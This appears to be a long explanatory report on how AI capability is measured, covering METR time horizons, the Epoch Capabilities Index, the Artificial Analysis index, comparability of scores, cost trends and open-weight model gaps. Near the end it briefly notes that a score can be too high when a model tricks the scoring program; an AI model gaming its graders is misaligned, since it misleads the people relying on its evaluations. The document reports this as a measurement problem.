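Moss fitted four curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. On a logarithmic chart, the exponential is a straight line, the quadratic bends upwards, the power law can bend either way, and the saturating curve levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts diverged. Moss calculated when each curve would reach horizons of one month and 125 years. The 125-year horizon is a milestone in some forecasts of AI that can automate coding. The ranges are 95% intervals.

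| Shape | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

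Moss considers these intervals too narrow because the analysis treated the human times as exact. With the exponential shape, the doubling time was 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), the same as METR's.

Kwa replied that METR had data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the exponential and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period well. Moss then added the older models and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well, though none of the smooth curves matched a visible kink where growth had sped up.

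METR's own case for the exponential is older and draws on its 2025 paper, which compared three curves on models up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than either linear growth or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a definite date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and because small differences in the early data would give wildly different ceilings. These are good reasons to reject extreme shapes, but they do not rule out Moss's mild upward bends.

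The kink could also be the point where two exponentials join. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis on LessWrong, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers train models by rewarding successful attempts, and forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. On this view, growth was exponential both before and after the change, and fitting one smooth curve to the whole period would show a gradual acceleration that did not happen.

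The choice of period and tasks affects the doubling time far more than errors in the human completion times do. METR's own estimates, which use different task suites and starting years, differ by more than a factor of two.

A different definition of the horizon can change the rate even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human contractors. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But the measure depends on the contractors' failure rate, which METR considers a poor guide to task difficulty.

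In the January note, Kwa accepted a theoretical argument that growth will eventually be superexponential. An AI that could do anything a person can would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. But there is little data on how sharply the curve will bend upward. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing this setting alone moves the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

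The newest measurements do not settle how firm the trend is. Doubling every 4.3 months from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours would put time horizons at 27 to 37 hours in autumn 2026. METR's week-long result for GPT-6 Astra, measured on the new suite, is slightly higher, but METR's error bars have typically been a factor of two in each direction.

### Who timed the hard tasks?

ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible error that could change the doubling time itself. The people who timed the harder tasks may have been better at their work than those who timed the easier ones. METR reports that contractors on software tasks had more experience than those on machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks, but the question for the trend is whether skill also rises with task length.

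If the people timing longer tasks work faster than those timing shorter ones, METR has understated the length of long tasks relative to short ones, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. If the people timing five-hour tasks were twice as fast as those timing four-minute ones, the horizon would have doubled 7.5 times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would be about 114 days instead of 131. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

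## How are scores from many tests combined into one index?

METR extends its chart by writing longer tasks, but researchers can also cover a long period by combining many short-lived tests. According to Epoch AI, models improve so fast that a benchmark can usually tell them apart for only one to three years before it saturates, so no single test spans the whole record.

Three mathematics tests show the problem. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates an American high-school competition, and FrontierMath has problems that are hard even for professional mathematicians. The table gives some of the scores in Epoch's database, with each model's value on an early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

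| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 111.7 | 54% | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 140.5 | | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150.0 | | 87% | 25% |

GSM8K could measure little further progress by the time of GPT-4, but GPT-4 solved almost nothing on the competition test. LLaMA-65B, a 2023 Meta model, and GPT-5 have no test in common here, so Epoch can compare them only through a chain of other models that were run on neighbouring tests.

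### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. It adapts item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, on one scale. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. The ECI treats each benchmark as if it were one long question with a score between 0 and 1:

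$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

$C$ is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as the model's ECI. $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and a model with $C = D$ should score 50%. CAISI uses the same curve without the slope $\alpha$, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can do one of them needs little improvement to do most of them.

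Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty of 145.4, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (a set of abstract puzzles).

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

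ARC-AGI is better than WeirdML at distinguishing two models near 145 on the index. It is nearly useless for two models at 165 and 170, which would both score above 98% on ARC-AGI but would still be about five percentage points apart on WeirdML.

Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Four-fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. Some of the scores came from Epoch's own tests and the rest from outside sources. For the public index, Epoch uses its own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. It admits that developers may pick their best results, and relies on the other two sources to limit the bias.

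GPT-4's 1% on the competition test makes the comparison above less reliable, because a much worse model might have scored the same. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

Epoch has also changed how it fits the formula, as Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The original method searched for the single set of values with the smallest squared errors. The Bayesian method produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval. The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives erratic ones less influence. It assumes less noise near the ends of the scale. If scores on a benchmark typically miss the curve by 10 percentage points where the curve is at 50%, they should miss by about 4 points where it is at 95%.

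### A worked example with two tests

In this invented case, four models have taken an easy test, a hard one, or both:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | |
| B | 50% | 12% |
| C | 73% | 27% |
| D | | 73% |

It helps to turn the formula around, so that capability is on one side without an exponential:

$$\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} = \alpha\,(C - D)$$

The left-hand side, the log-odds, is about −2 for a score of 12%, −1 for 27%, 0 for 50% and +1 for 73%.

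Models B and C took both tests. From B to C, the log-odds rise by 1 on both the easy test (from 0 to 1) and the hard test (from −2 to −1), so the two tests have the same slope. If the hard test's log-odds had risen by 2, its slope would be twice as steep.

In log-odds, C is at −1 and D is at +1 on the hard test, so they are 2 units apart. On the easy test, A is at −1 and C is at +1, also 2 units apart. D is therefore as far above C as C is above A, although A and D never took the same test.

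The scores cannot determine the numbers on the scale. Adding the same amount $\delta$ to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Nor does dividing them all by some number $k$ while multiplying the slopes by $k$:

$$\alpha\,(C - D) = k\alpha\left(\frac{C+\delta}{k} - \frac{D+\delta}{k}\right)$$

Fixing two models removes this freedom. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If C and D are those two models, then 2 units of log-odds equal 20 points, so the slope is 0.1. Then A is at 110 and B at 120, while the easy test has a difficulty of 120 and the hard one 140. The formula also predicts the scores missing from the table. A should score about 5% on the hard test, since $0.1 \times (110 - 140) = -3$, and D should score about 95% on the easy one.

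Real scores never agree this neatly, so Epoch finds the values that best fit more than a thousand of them together. Adding data shifts these values slightly, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody retests it. Epoch fixes the ECI of two anchor models, which therefore have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

### What an ECI point means

An ECI of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores, because the zero and the size of a point are conventions, as on a temperature scale. The index has no maximum. A model that scores ten points higher than another has about 2.2 times the odds of success on WeirdML and about 8 times the odds on ARC-AGI.

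Epoch AI suggests that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This assumes that the logistic curve is the right shape. The formula treats a rise in a test score from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%, because both add one unit of log-odds, but it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the two rises need equal amounts of extra ability.

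Equal steps on the ECI can also go with multiplying steps on another measure. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons. They drew a line through about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. On the paper's original scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65, the relation is:

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

A fixed gain in $C$ therefore multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, so the same progress can appear as a straight line on Epoch's chart and an exponential curve on METR's. The capability of the best models had been rising by 0.55 units a year (95% interval: 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that rate, the horizon grows about 7.6-fold a year, doubling roughly every four months.

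The two anchor models are about 0.84 apart on the paper's scale and 20 apart on the ECI, so the yearly gain converts to about 13 ECI points, and one doubling of the time horizon to about 4.5. Epoch's rule of thumb when it launched the index was 5 points per doubling. That rule may not hold for later models, since nothing in the formula ties the ECI to how long tasks take humans. The fit also doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the straight line in the paper is a finding, not an assumption of the method. Epoch can check whether progress has sped up or slowed by looking for a change in the line's slope. Anthropic does this with an internal version of the index, the AECI, which adds its own benchmarks and unreleased models.

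METR now has an index as well, called the MCI. Kinniment and colleagues report it alongside the time horizon in the November 2026 update and describe the modelling method in a separate appendix. In principle, a statistical index doesn't need data on how long tasks take humans, and Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores used none.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method. It chooses a set of tests, runs every model on all of them, and takes a weighted average. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026, with nine tests:

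| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Completes tasks from multi-week business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes open-source code to a standard that maintainers would accept | 15% |
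| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks on a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Does scientific research tasks on a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solves 40 difficult physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers 3,000 factual questions | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answers 1,000 hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% |

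Artificial Analysis wrote AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience itself. Other tests in the index come from AI businesses: FrontierCode from Cognition, GDP.pdf from Surge AI, and AutomationBench from Zapier. Artificial Analysis wants tests that resemble real use, that the best models have not saturated, and that developers cannot prepare for. Version 5 is the first in which most of the index (60%) comes from tests with private questions or answers.

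The weights are a judgement about what matters. A 20-point gain on FrontierCode raises a model's index by 3 points, while the same gain on GDP.pdf raises it by 1. A third of the AA-Omniscience weight rewards models for not making up answers rather than for knowing more. The average also treats a rise from 10% to 20% on a test as equal to one from 85% to 95%. In the ECI formula, the second rise is 1.5 times as large as the first.

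AA-Briefcase doesn't produce a percentage score directly, so Artificial Analysis calculates one from each model's rating. AI models grade the work. One panel of three judges handles the pass-or-fail checks, and a different panel of three compares two models' work on the same task. Artificial Analysis turns the results into an Elo rating, as used in chess, with GPT-5.5 at medium effort fixed at 1000. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2000, so a rating of 1500 becomes 50% and contributes 7.5 points to the index. The company freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so that models added later don't change it.

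Freezing keeps scores stable within a version. Between versions they are not comparable, as the leading scores from 2026 show:

| Month | Version | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| August | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| October | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| November | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |

The drop from 63 to 58 came with a switch to different, harder tests and does not mean that the best model got worse. Smaller changes in method can also shift scores. In August, Artificial Analysis upgraded the AI models that grade answers, and scores rose slightly even though the tested models were the same. Rankings mostly stayed the same.

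The company has to choose between keeping the index consistent over time and keeping its tests relevant. For the September update, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the best models had saturated it. It had held back earlier changes to keep the index stable through several big launches, but decided that models were improving too fast to keep waiting. Alongside version 5, it launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale. The Intelligence Index is therefore better for comparing the models on sale in a given month than for tracking progress over time.

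In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first of 74 models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The median score of comparable models was 40. Fable 5.2 was also among the slowest models and, at $26.54 per task, the most expensive of the 73 with a listed cost. Neither cost nor speed affects its score. Artificial Analysis (2026) began reporting cost, time and text output per task separately in June, and buyers have to weigh these themselves.

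### Does one number describe a model?

Combining scores into a single index means assuming that models differ mainly in overall capability, and only a little in what they are good at. Ho and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity, though they say it is strictly false. The surprisingly close agreement between scores on different tests supports it.

Epoch AI used rank correlations to measure how similarly benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds. The ECI's median correlation with the benchmarks that go into it was 0.90, though its correlation with one of them was only 0.46.

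The index can also help predict results outside it. In the time-horizon comparison, the capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithmic horizons of the models that Ho and colleagues had set aside. The median for individual benchmarks was 62%, and a few predicted the horizons less accurately than guessing the average would have.

These figures probably overstate the case, because models from different years differ in almost everything. Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, any reasonable test will rank GPT-2 below Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will show higher correlations. The index is a weaker guide for someone choosing between two models released in the same month. In Epoch's early data, GPT-5 mini at medium effort had a lower ECI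 than a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro (142 versus 146) but a higher score on FrontierMath (19% versus 10%).

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for a pattern in such differences. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then the sum that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. The first of these sums, or components, accounted for about half of the variation and gave similar positive weights to tests of science, coding and mathematics, as a measure of general capability would.

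The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant when compared with random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and completing multi-step office tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their own fit. Claude models did better than predicted on software repairs and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

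One component may explain so much of the variation in scores because models have a single underlying ability that helps with everything, or because developers improve many unrelated abilities at the same time to meet customer demand. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for many abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. If so, a high ECI is a poor predictor of performance on tasks that no developer has worked on.

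People fit a single scale even less well. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single ranking of abilities can produce both results. In summer 2026, researchers extended the ECI to four separate skills: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and the question-answering that older benchmarks tested. This version was much better than a single scale at predicting scores that had not been used to fit it.

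However, it needed more data than exists. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test, or about six per test-taker. Without extra assumptions, such as that each new model in a family probably improves on the last, repeated runs produced different sets of skills. Even with those assumptions, four out of ten runs placed the human groups differently. A single number leaves out real differences between models, but it is about as much as the present data can reliably determine.

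Whoever picks the benchmarks partly decides what "general" capability means. The set in the 2025 paper leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. The method uses each benchmark's average score, so splitting one test into two halves would double its influence without changing the questions. Fitting the model question by question would avoid this, but few testers publish results in that detail. *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the American research institute Ai2, examines benchmarks one question at a time to find out which capabilities they measure.

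The choice of tests can change conclusions about whole groups of models. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its index, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. One possible reason is that the new version has a larger share of private tests. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. If so, indices based on public tests would understate the gap.

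Reporting a separate score for each skill partly solves this problem. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, shows the four category scores behind each model's Intelligence Index. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from France, scores 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The overall score would be a poor guide for a buyer who wanted help with office documents or physics.

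Epoch publishes separate ECIs for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the general index. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The cybersecurity ECI also uses tests that are not in the general index, so a specialised model can have a cybersecurity score without a general one.

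## When can scores from different times and testers be compared?

An index is only as good as the scores that go into it, and two testers can get very different scores from the same model. Suppose one tester reports that a model repaired 8 of the 20 broken spreadsheets in the hypothetical benchmark, and another reports 15. Both may have counted correctly. Their scores are comparable only if they kept all of these the same:

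- the task set, since one tester may have removed files that turned out to be impossible to fix
- the scorer, since one program may accept a total that is a cent off and the other may not
- the scaffold and its tools
- the budget of time and tokens (the words and word fragments in which models read and write)
- the number of attempts, and whether the score is the average attempt or the best one
- the model's exact version and settings, such as how much it reasons before answering

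The number of attempts alone can turn a weak result into a strong one. If a model repairs a certain file 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - 0.7^k$, which is 66% for three attempts and 97% for ten. Nguyen and Fithian found that real attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, so extra attempts help less than they would if they were independent. But the way testers count attempts still matters. Kimi K3 finished the British and American institutes' simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, which is a 10% success rate if every attempt counts and a success if only the best one does.

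### When a developer's figure and an independent one differ

In CAISI's work on GLM-5.2, a difference in scores can be traced to the short prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics. A tester unaware of the prompt would have reported a lower score than Z.ai and might have suspected the company of exaggerating.

Sources often disagree because they use different tests. Z.ai reported that its next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known security vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says that score was higher than those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch's cybersecurity index and put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of half a year earlier.

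Z.ai's own results partly explain this. On ExploitBench, which requires models to develop working attacks on real vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored below both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a flaw and building an attack on it are different skills, and a developer whose model leads on only one can give that result the most prominence.

Counting wins over many benchmarks can still mislead if the developer picked the benchmarks. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But UK AISI and CAISI found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyberattacks.

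Developers' comparisons can also be reliable. Moonshot's benchmarks for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, showed it roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) compared this result with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at the time, which put Kimi at 55 points, Opus 5.5 at 58 and Astra at 53.

### How much the budget matters

A scaffold can affect scores as much as a new model, as the gain of almost 40% in AISI's comparison showed. Computing budget can have an even larger effect. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and their scores on many tasks keep rising as testers let them write more.

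*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarizes a study that applied METR's method to hacking tasks. In that study, GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours.

That is a 3.4-fold increase, or about 1.8 doublings. In the same study, horizons had doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, so the larger budget raised the model's horizon as much as about ten months of progress would have. Part of the rise may be luck, though, because the model retried only the tasks it had failed.

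Two models' scores are not comparable if one model gets a larger budget than the other. Giving both the same number of tokens is fairer, but token prices differ between models. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5, so a tester who fixed the spending instead would let Kimi generate twice as many output tokens. Both rules are valid, but they can produce different rankings.

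### What to do about old models

Comparisons over time have an extra difficulty, because scaffolds and prompts improve along with the models. An evaluator can retest an old model with today's scaffold or keep its original score. Suppose the spreadsheet test gave these results:

| | 2024 scaffold | Today's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Today's model | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

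Someone who kept the original score would report a rise from 4 to 15 files, which is what users experienced, since nobody in 2024 had today's scaffold. Someone who retested the old model with today's scaffold would report a rise from 7 to 15, which is closer to the improvement in the model alone. But that gain also depends on the scaffold. With the 2024 scaffold, the newer model's advantage is 5 files instead of 8, because the old scaffold gives it less support.

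Whether to retest old models or keep their original scores depends on the question. Retesting is right for a researcher studying how training methods have improved, or for anyone who wants to know what an attacker could do today with an old model. An economist explaining why companies bought more AI in 2025 than in 2024 should keep the original scores.

*Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, a LessWrong post about the WeirdML benchmark, reports tests of all the major older models still available through developers' programming interfaces (APIs), back to the GPT-4 of June 2023. For *Are open models catching up*, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested pinned versions of closed models, which are fixed copies that developers keep available under a specific name. It followed other testers' rules wherever its results shared a chart with theirs. It also split the history into eras, each with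 the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

Once a developer retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can run it again, so only its old scores remain, along with any flaws in the tests that produced them. Testers can still rerun old open-weight models, because anyone can keep a copy. If they do so with better scaffolds but take the closed models' scores from old records, the open-weight models will seem to have been closer to the frontier than they were.

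### When the test itself changes

Repairing a faulty test changes its scores. For example, a benchmark might have 100 tasks, 10 of which have wrong answer keys. A model that solves 81 of the 90 sound tasks and gets no credit on the faulty ones scores 81%. If the testers remove the faulty tasks, its score rises to 90%, and a reader who compares the two figures sees a nine-point gain even though the model has not changed.

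Such faults are common. Epoch AI graded eight more benchmarks in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that one was "Verified", three were "Flawed", and four had too little information for a verdict. Repairing or adding to a benchmark also does not change all models' scores equally. METR's January 2026 revision, for example, lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's.

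Changing the mix of tests in an index can have the same effect. When Artificial Analysis switched to version 5 of its index, a reader who compared the closed models' lead just before and just after could have concluded that open-weight models had suddenly fallen much further behind.

Epoch's index, the ECI, also changed when it moved to its Bayesian method on 4 November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166 in late October, before the change. Any comparison with a newer model should therefore take all three scores from the current table, where every value was produced by the same method.

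### Cost as a second axis

Most charts of AI progress show the best score at each date, regardless of cost. Suppose last year's best model scored 60% at $10 per task. This year, one model scores 70% at $30 per task, and another scores 60% at $0.80. The chart shows the ten-point rise but not the tripled cost, and it omits the second model, which matters more to many buyers.

Epoch AI measures this missing part by holding the score fixed and following the price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked at five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For a given score, they found the cheapest way to reach it at different times over three years. The price fell by about 47% per quarter. After four quarters, the remaining share is

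$$(1 - 0.47)^4 \approx 0.079$$

or about one-thirteenth, hence the headline figure of a 13-fold fall each year.

Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could reach that score for an average of $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004, about 725 times less by their estimate. The price fell roughly 80-fold per year, far faster than average. Prices drop fastest when a level of performance is new, at first by a factor of 75 per year and two years later by a factor of 4.7. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

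The rate also depends on the subject. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold on games. Other researchers' estimates vary even more:

- On WeirdML, the cost of a given score halved about every two months, which is 64-fold a year. Matching the 2023 GPT-4 went from about 60 cents to about a seventh of a cent.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites falls of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.
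- A talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, gives a range from 9-fold to 900-fold.

"Thirteenfold" is therefore an average over a particular set of tests, and Roodman and Bye themselves warn against reading it as exact.

A buyer's bill may not fall nearly that fast. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analysed about 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers. When Zhu tracked each model's price separately, as statistical agencies do with software, prices fell by 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%. Adjusted for the rising quality of the models on sale, they fell by 0.73 log points, or roughly half, each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more and more tokens.

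A halving in price is much smaller than a 13-fold fall, but the two studies measure different things. Epoch tracks the price of the cheapest model that can still reach an old score. Zhu's index tracks prices across the whole market, where many customers pay for newer or better-known models. A company that still needs only the 2025 level of performance can save a lot by switching models, while one that always uses the latest reasoning model may save nothing. Neither study measures sellers' costs. Nils Lehr, commenting on the Epoch article, pointed out that AI companies make losses, so investors may be paying for part of the price fall.

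Zhu also checked how much the result depends on the benchmarks used to measure quality. Dropping those flagged for contamination (test questions that may have been in the training data) left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but moved the price trend by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds the size of the trend itself. A set of benchmarks can therefore be good enough to rank models but poor for measuring the distances between them.

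### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones involve most of these problems. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score.

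Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December 2026, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December, when Raschka did the calculation, the gap had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. Measured to 23 October, when customers could first use Kimi through Moonshot's API, the gap is 52 days. The same two scores can therefore give a gap of under two months or about three months, depending on the end date used.

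Most other estimates are longer. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI compared recent open-weight models with closed ones on its cyber tests. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its own estimates since 2025, including one for a test in which models reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

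| Source | Date | Open-weight models | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best available | General (ECI) | 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cyber | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best since January | General (ECI) | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Best available | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
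| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber (ECI) | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General (Progress Index) | 3 months |

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different capabilities. The estimates of three or four months are for general capability, while the longer ones are mostly for narrower skills or for test suites that include them. CAISI saw the same unevenness in an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which was weaker than even older US models such as GPT-5 and Opus 4 on agentic cyber and software tasks.

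Whether the tests are public matters about as much. In the LessWrong analysis, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. This fits Epoch's suspicion that the developers of open-weight models tune them more to public tests. CAISI's use of some tests that developers have never seen probably helps explain its long estimate too. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on those tests than DeepSeek's technical report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

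The estimates also concern different models on different dates. Epoch published its cyber estimate before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. That estimate is for GLM-5.3, which dates from August. Mantell and Stewart describe it as level with the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago", counting back from October. If so, the gap was four or five months when Z.ai announced the model, which is within AISI's range. Raschka's three months and Epoch's six to seven are therefore compatible, because Raschka's estimate is for the general ability of a month-old model, while Epoch's is for hacking by a model about two months old.

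It is harder to say whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI's cyber estimate was 6–10 months for most of 2025 and has since fallen, while Epoch's general estimate rose from three months to four. The LessWrong analysis found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. On Raschka's measure, however, R1 was 130 days behind, further than the earlier Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) or the later Kimi K3 (95 days).

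Months are an awkward unit for the gap between open-weight and closed models because they depend on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI equated its four-month gap with 8 ECI points. At the rate of about 13 points a year implied by Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper, 8 points would have been more than seven months. If the best closed models improve twice as fast, the same difference in ability equals half as many months, even though open-weight models are no closer in ability.

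These estimates all depend on which closed models are counted as well. Raschka includes only those that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The gap would be longer if it were measured from the day a laboratory first had such a model.

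## When does a score misstate what a model can do?

Two testers can use the same tasks, scaffold and budget, get the same score, and both misjudge what the model can do. The score is too high if the model saw the answers in training or tricked the scoring program. It is too low if the model refused to answer some questions or if some tasks were impossible. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of AI coding until early 2026, had errors in both directions.

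### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data, because its 500 tasks are real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its repair passes hidden tests. But the original fixes are public, and developers train their models on public code.

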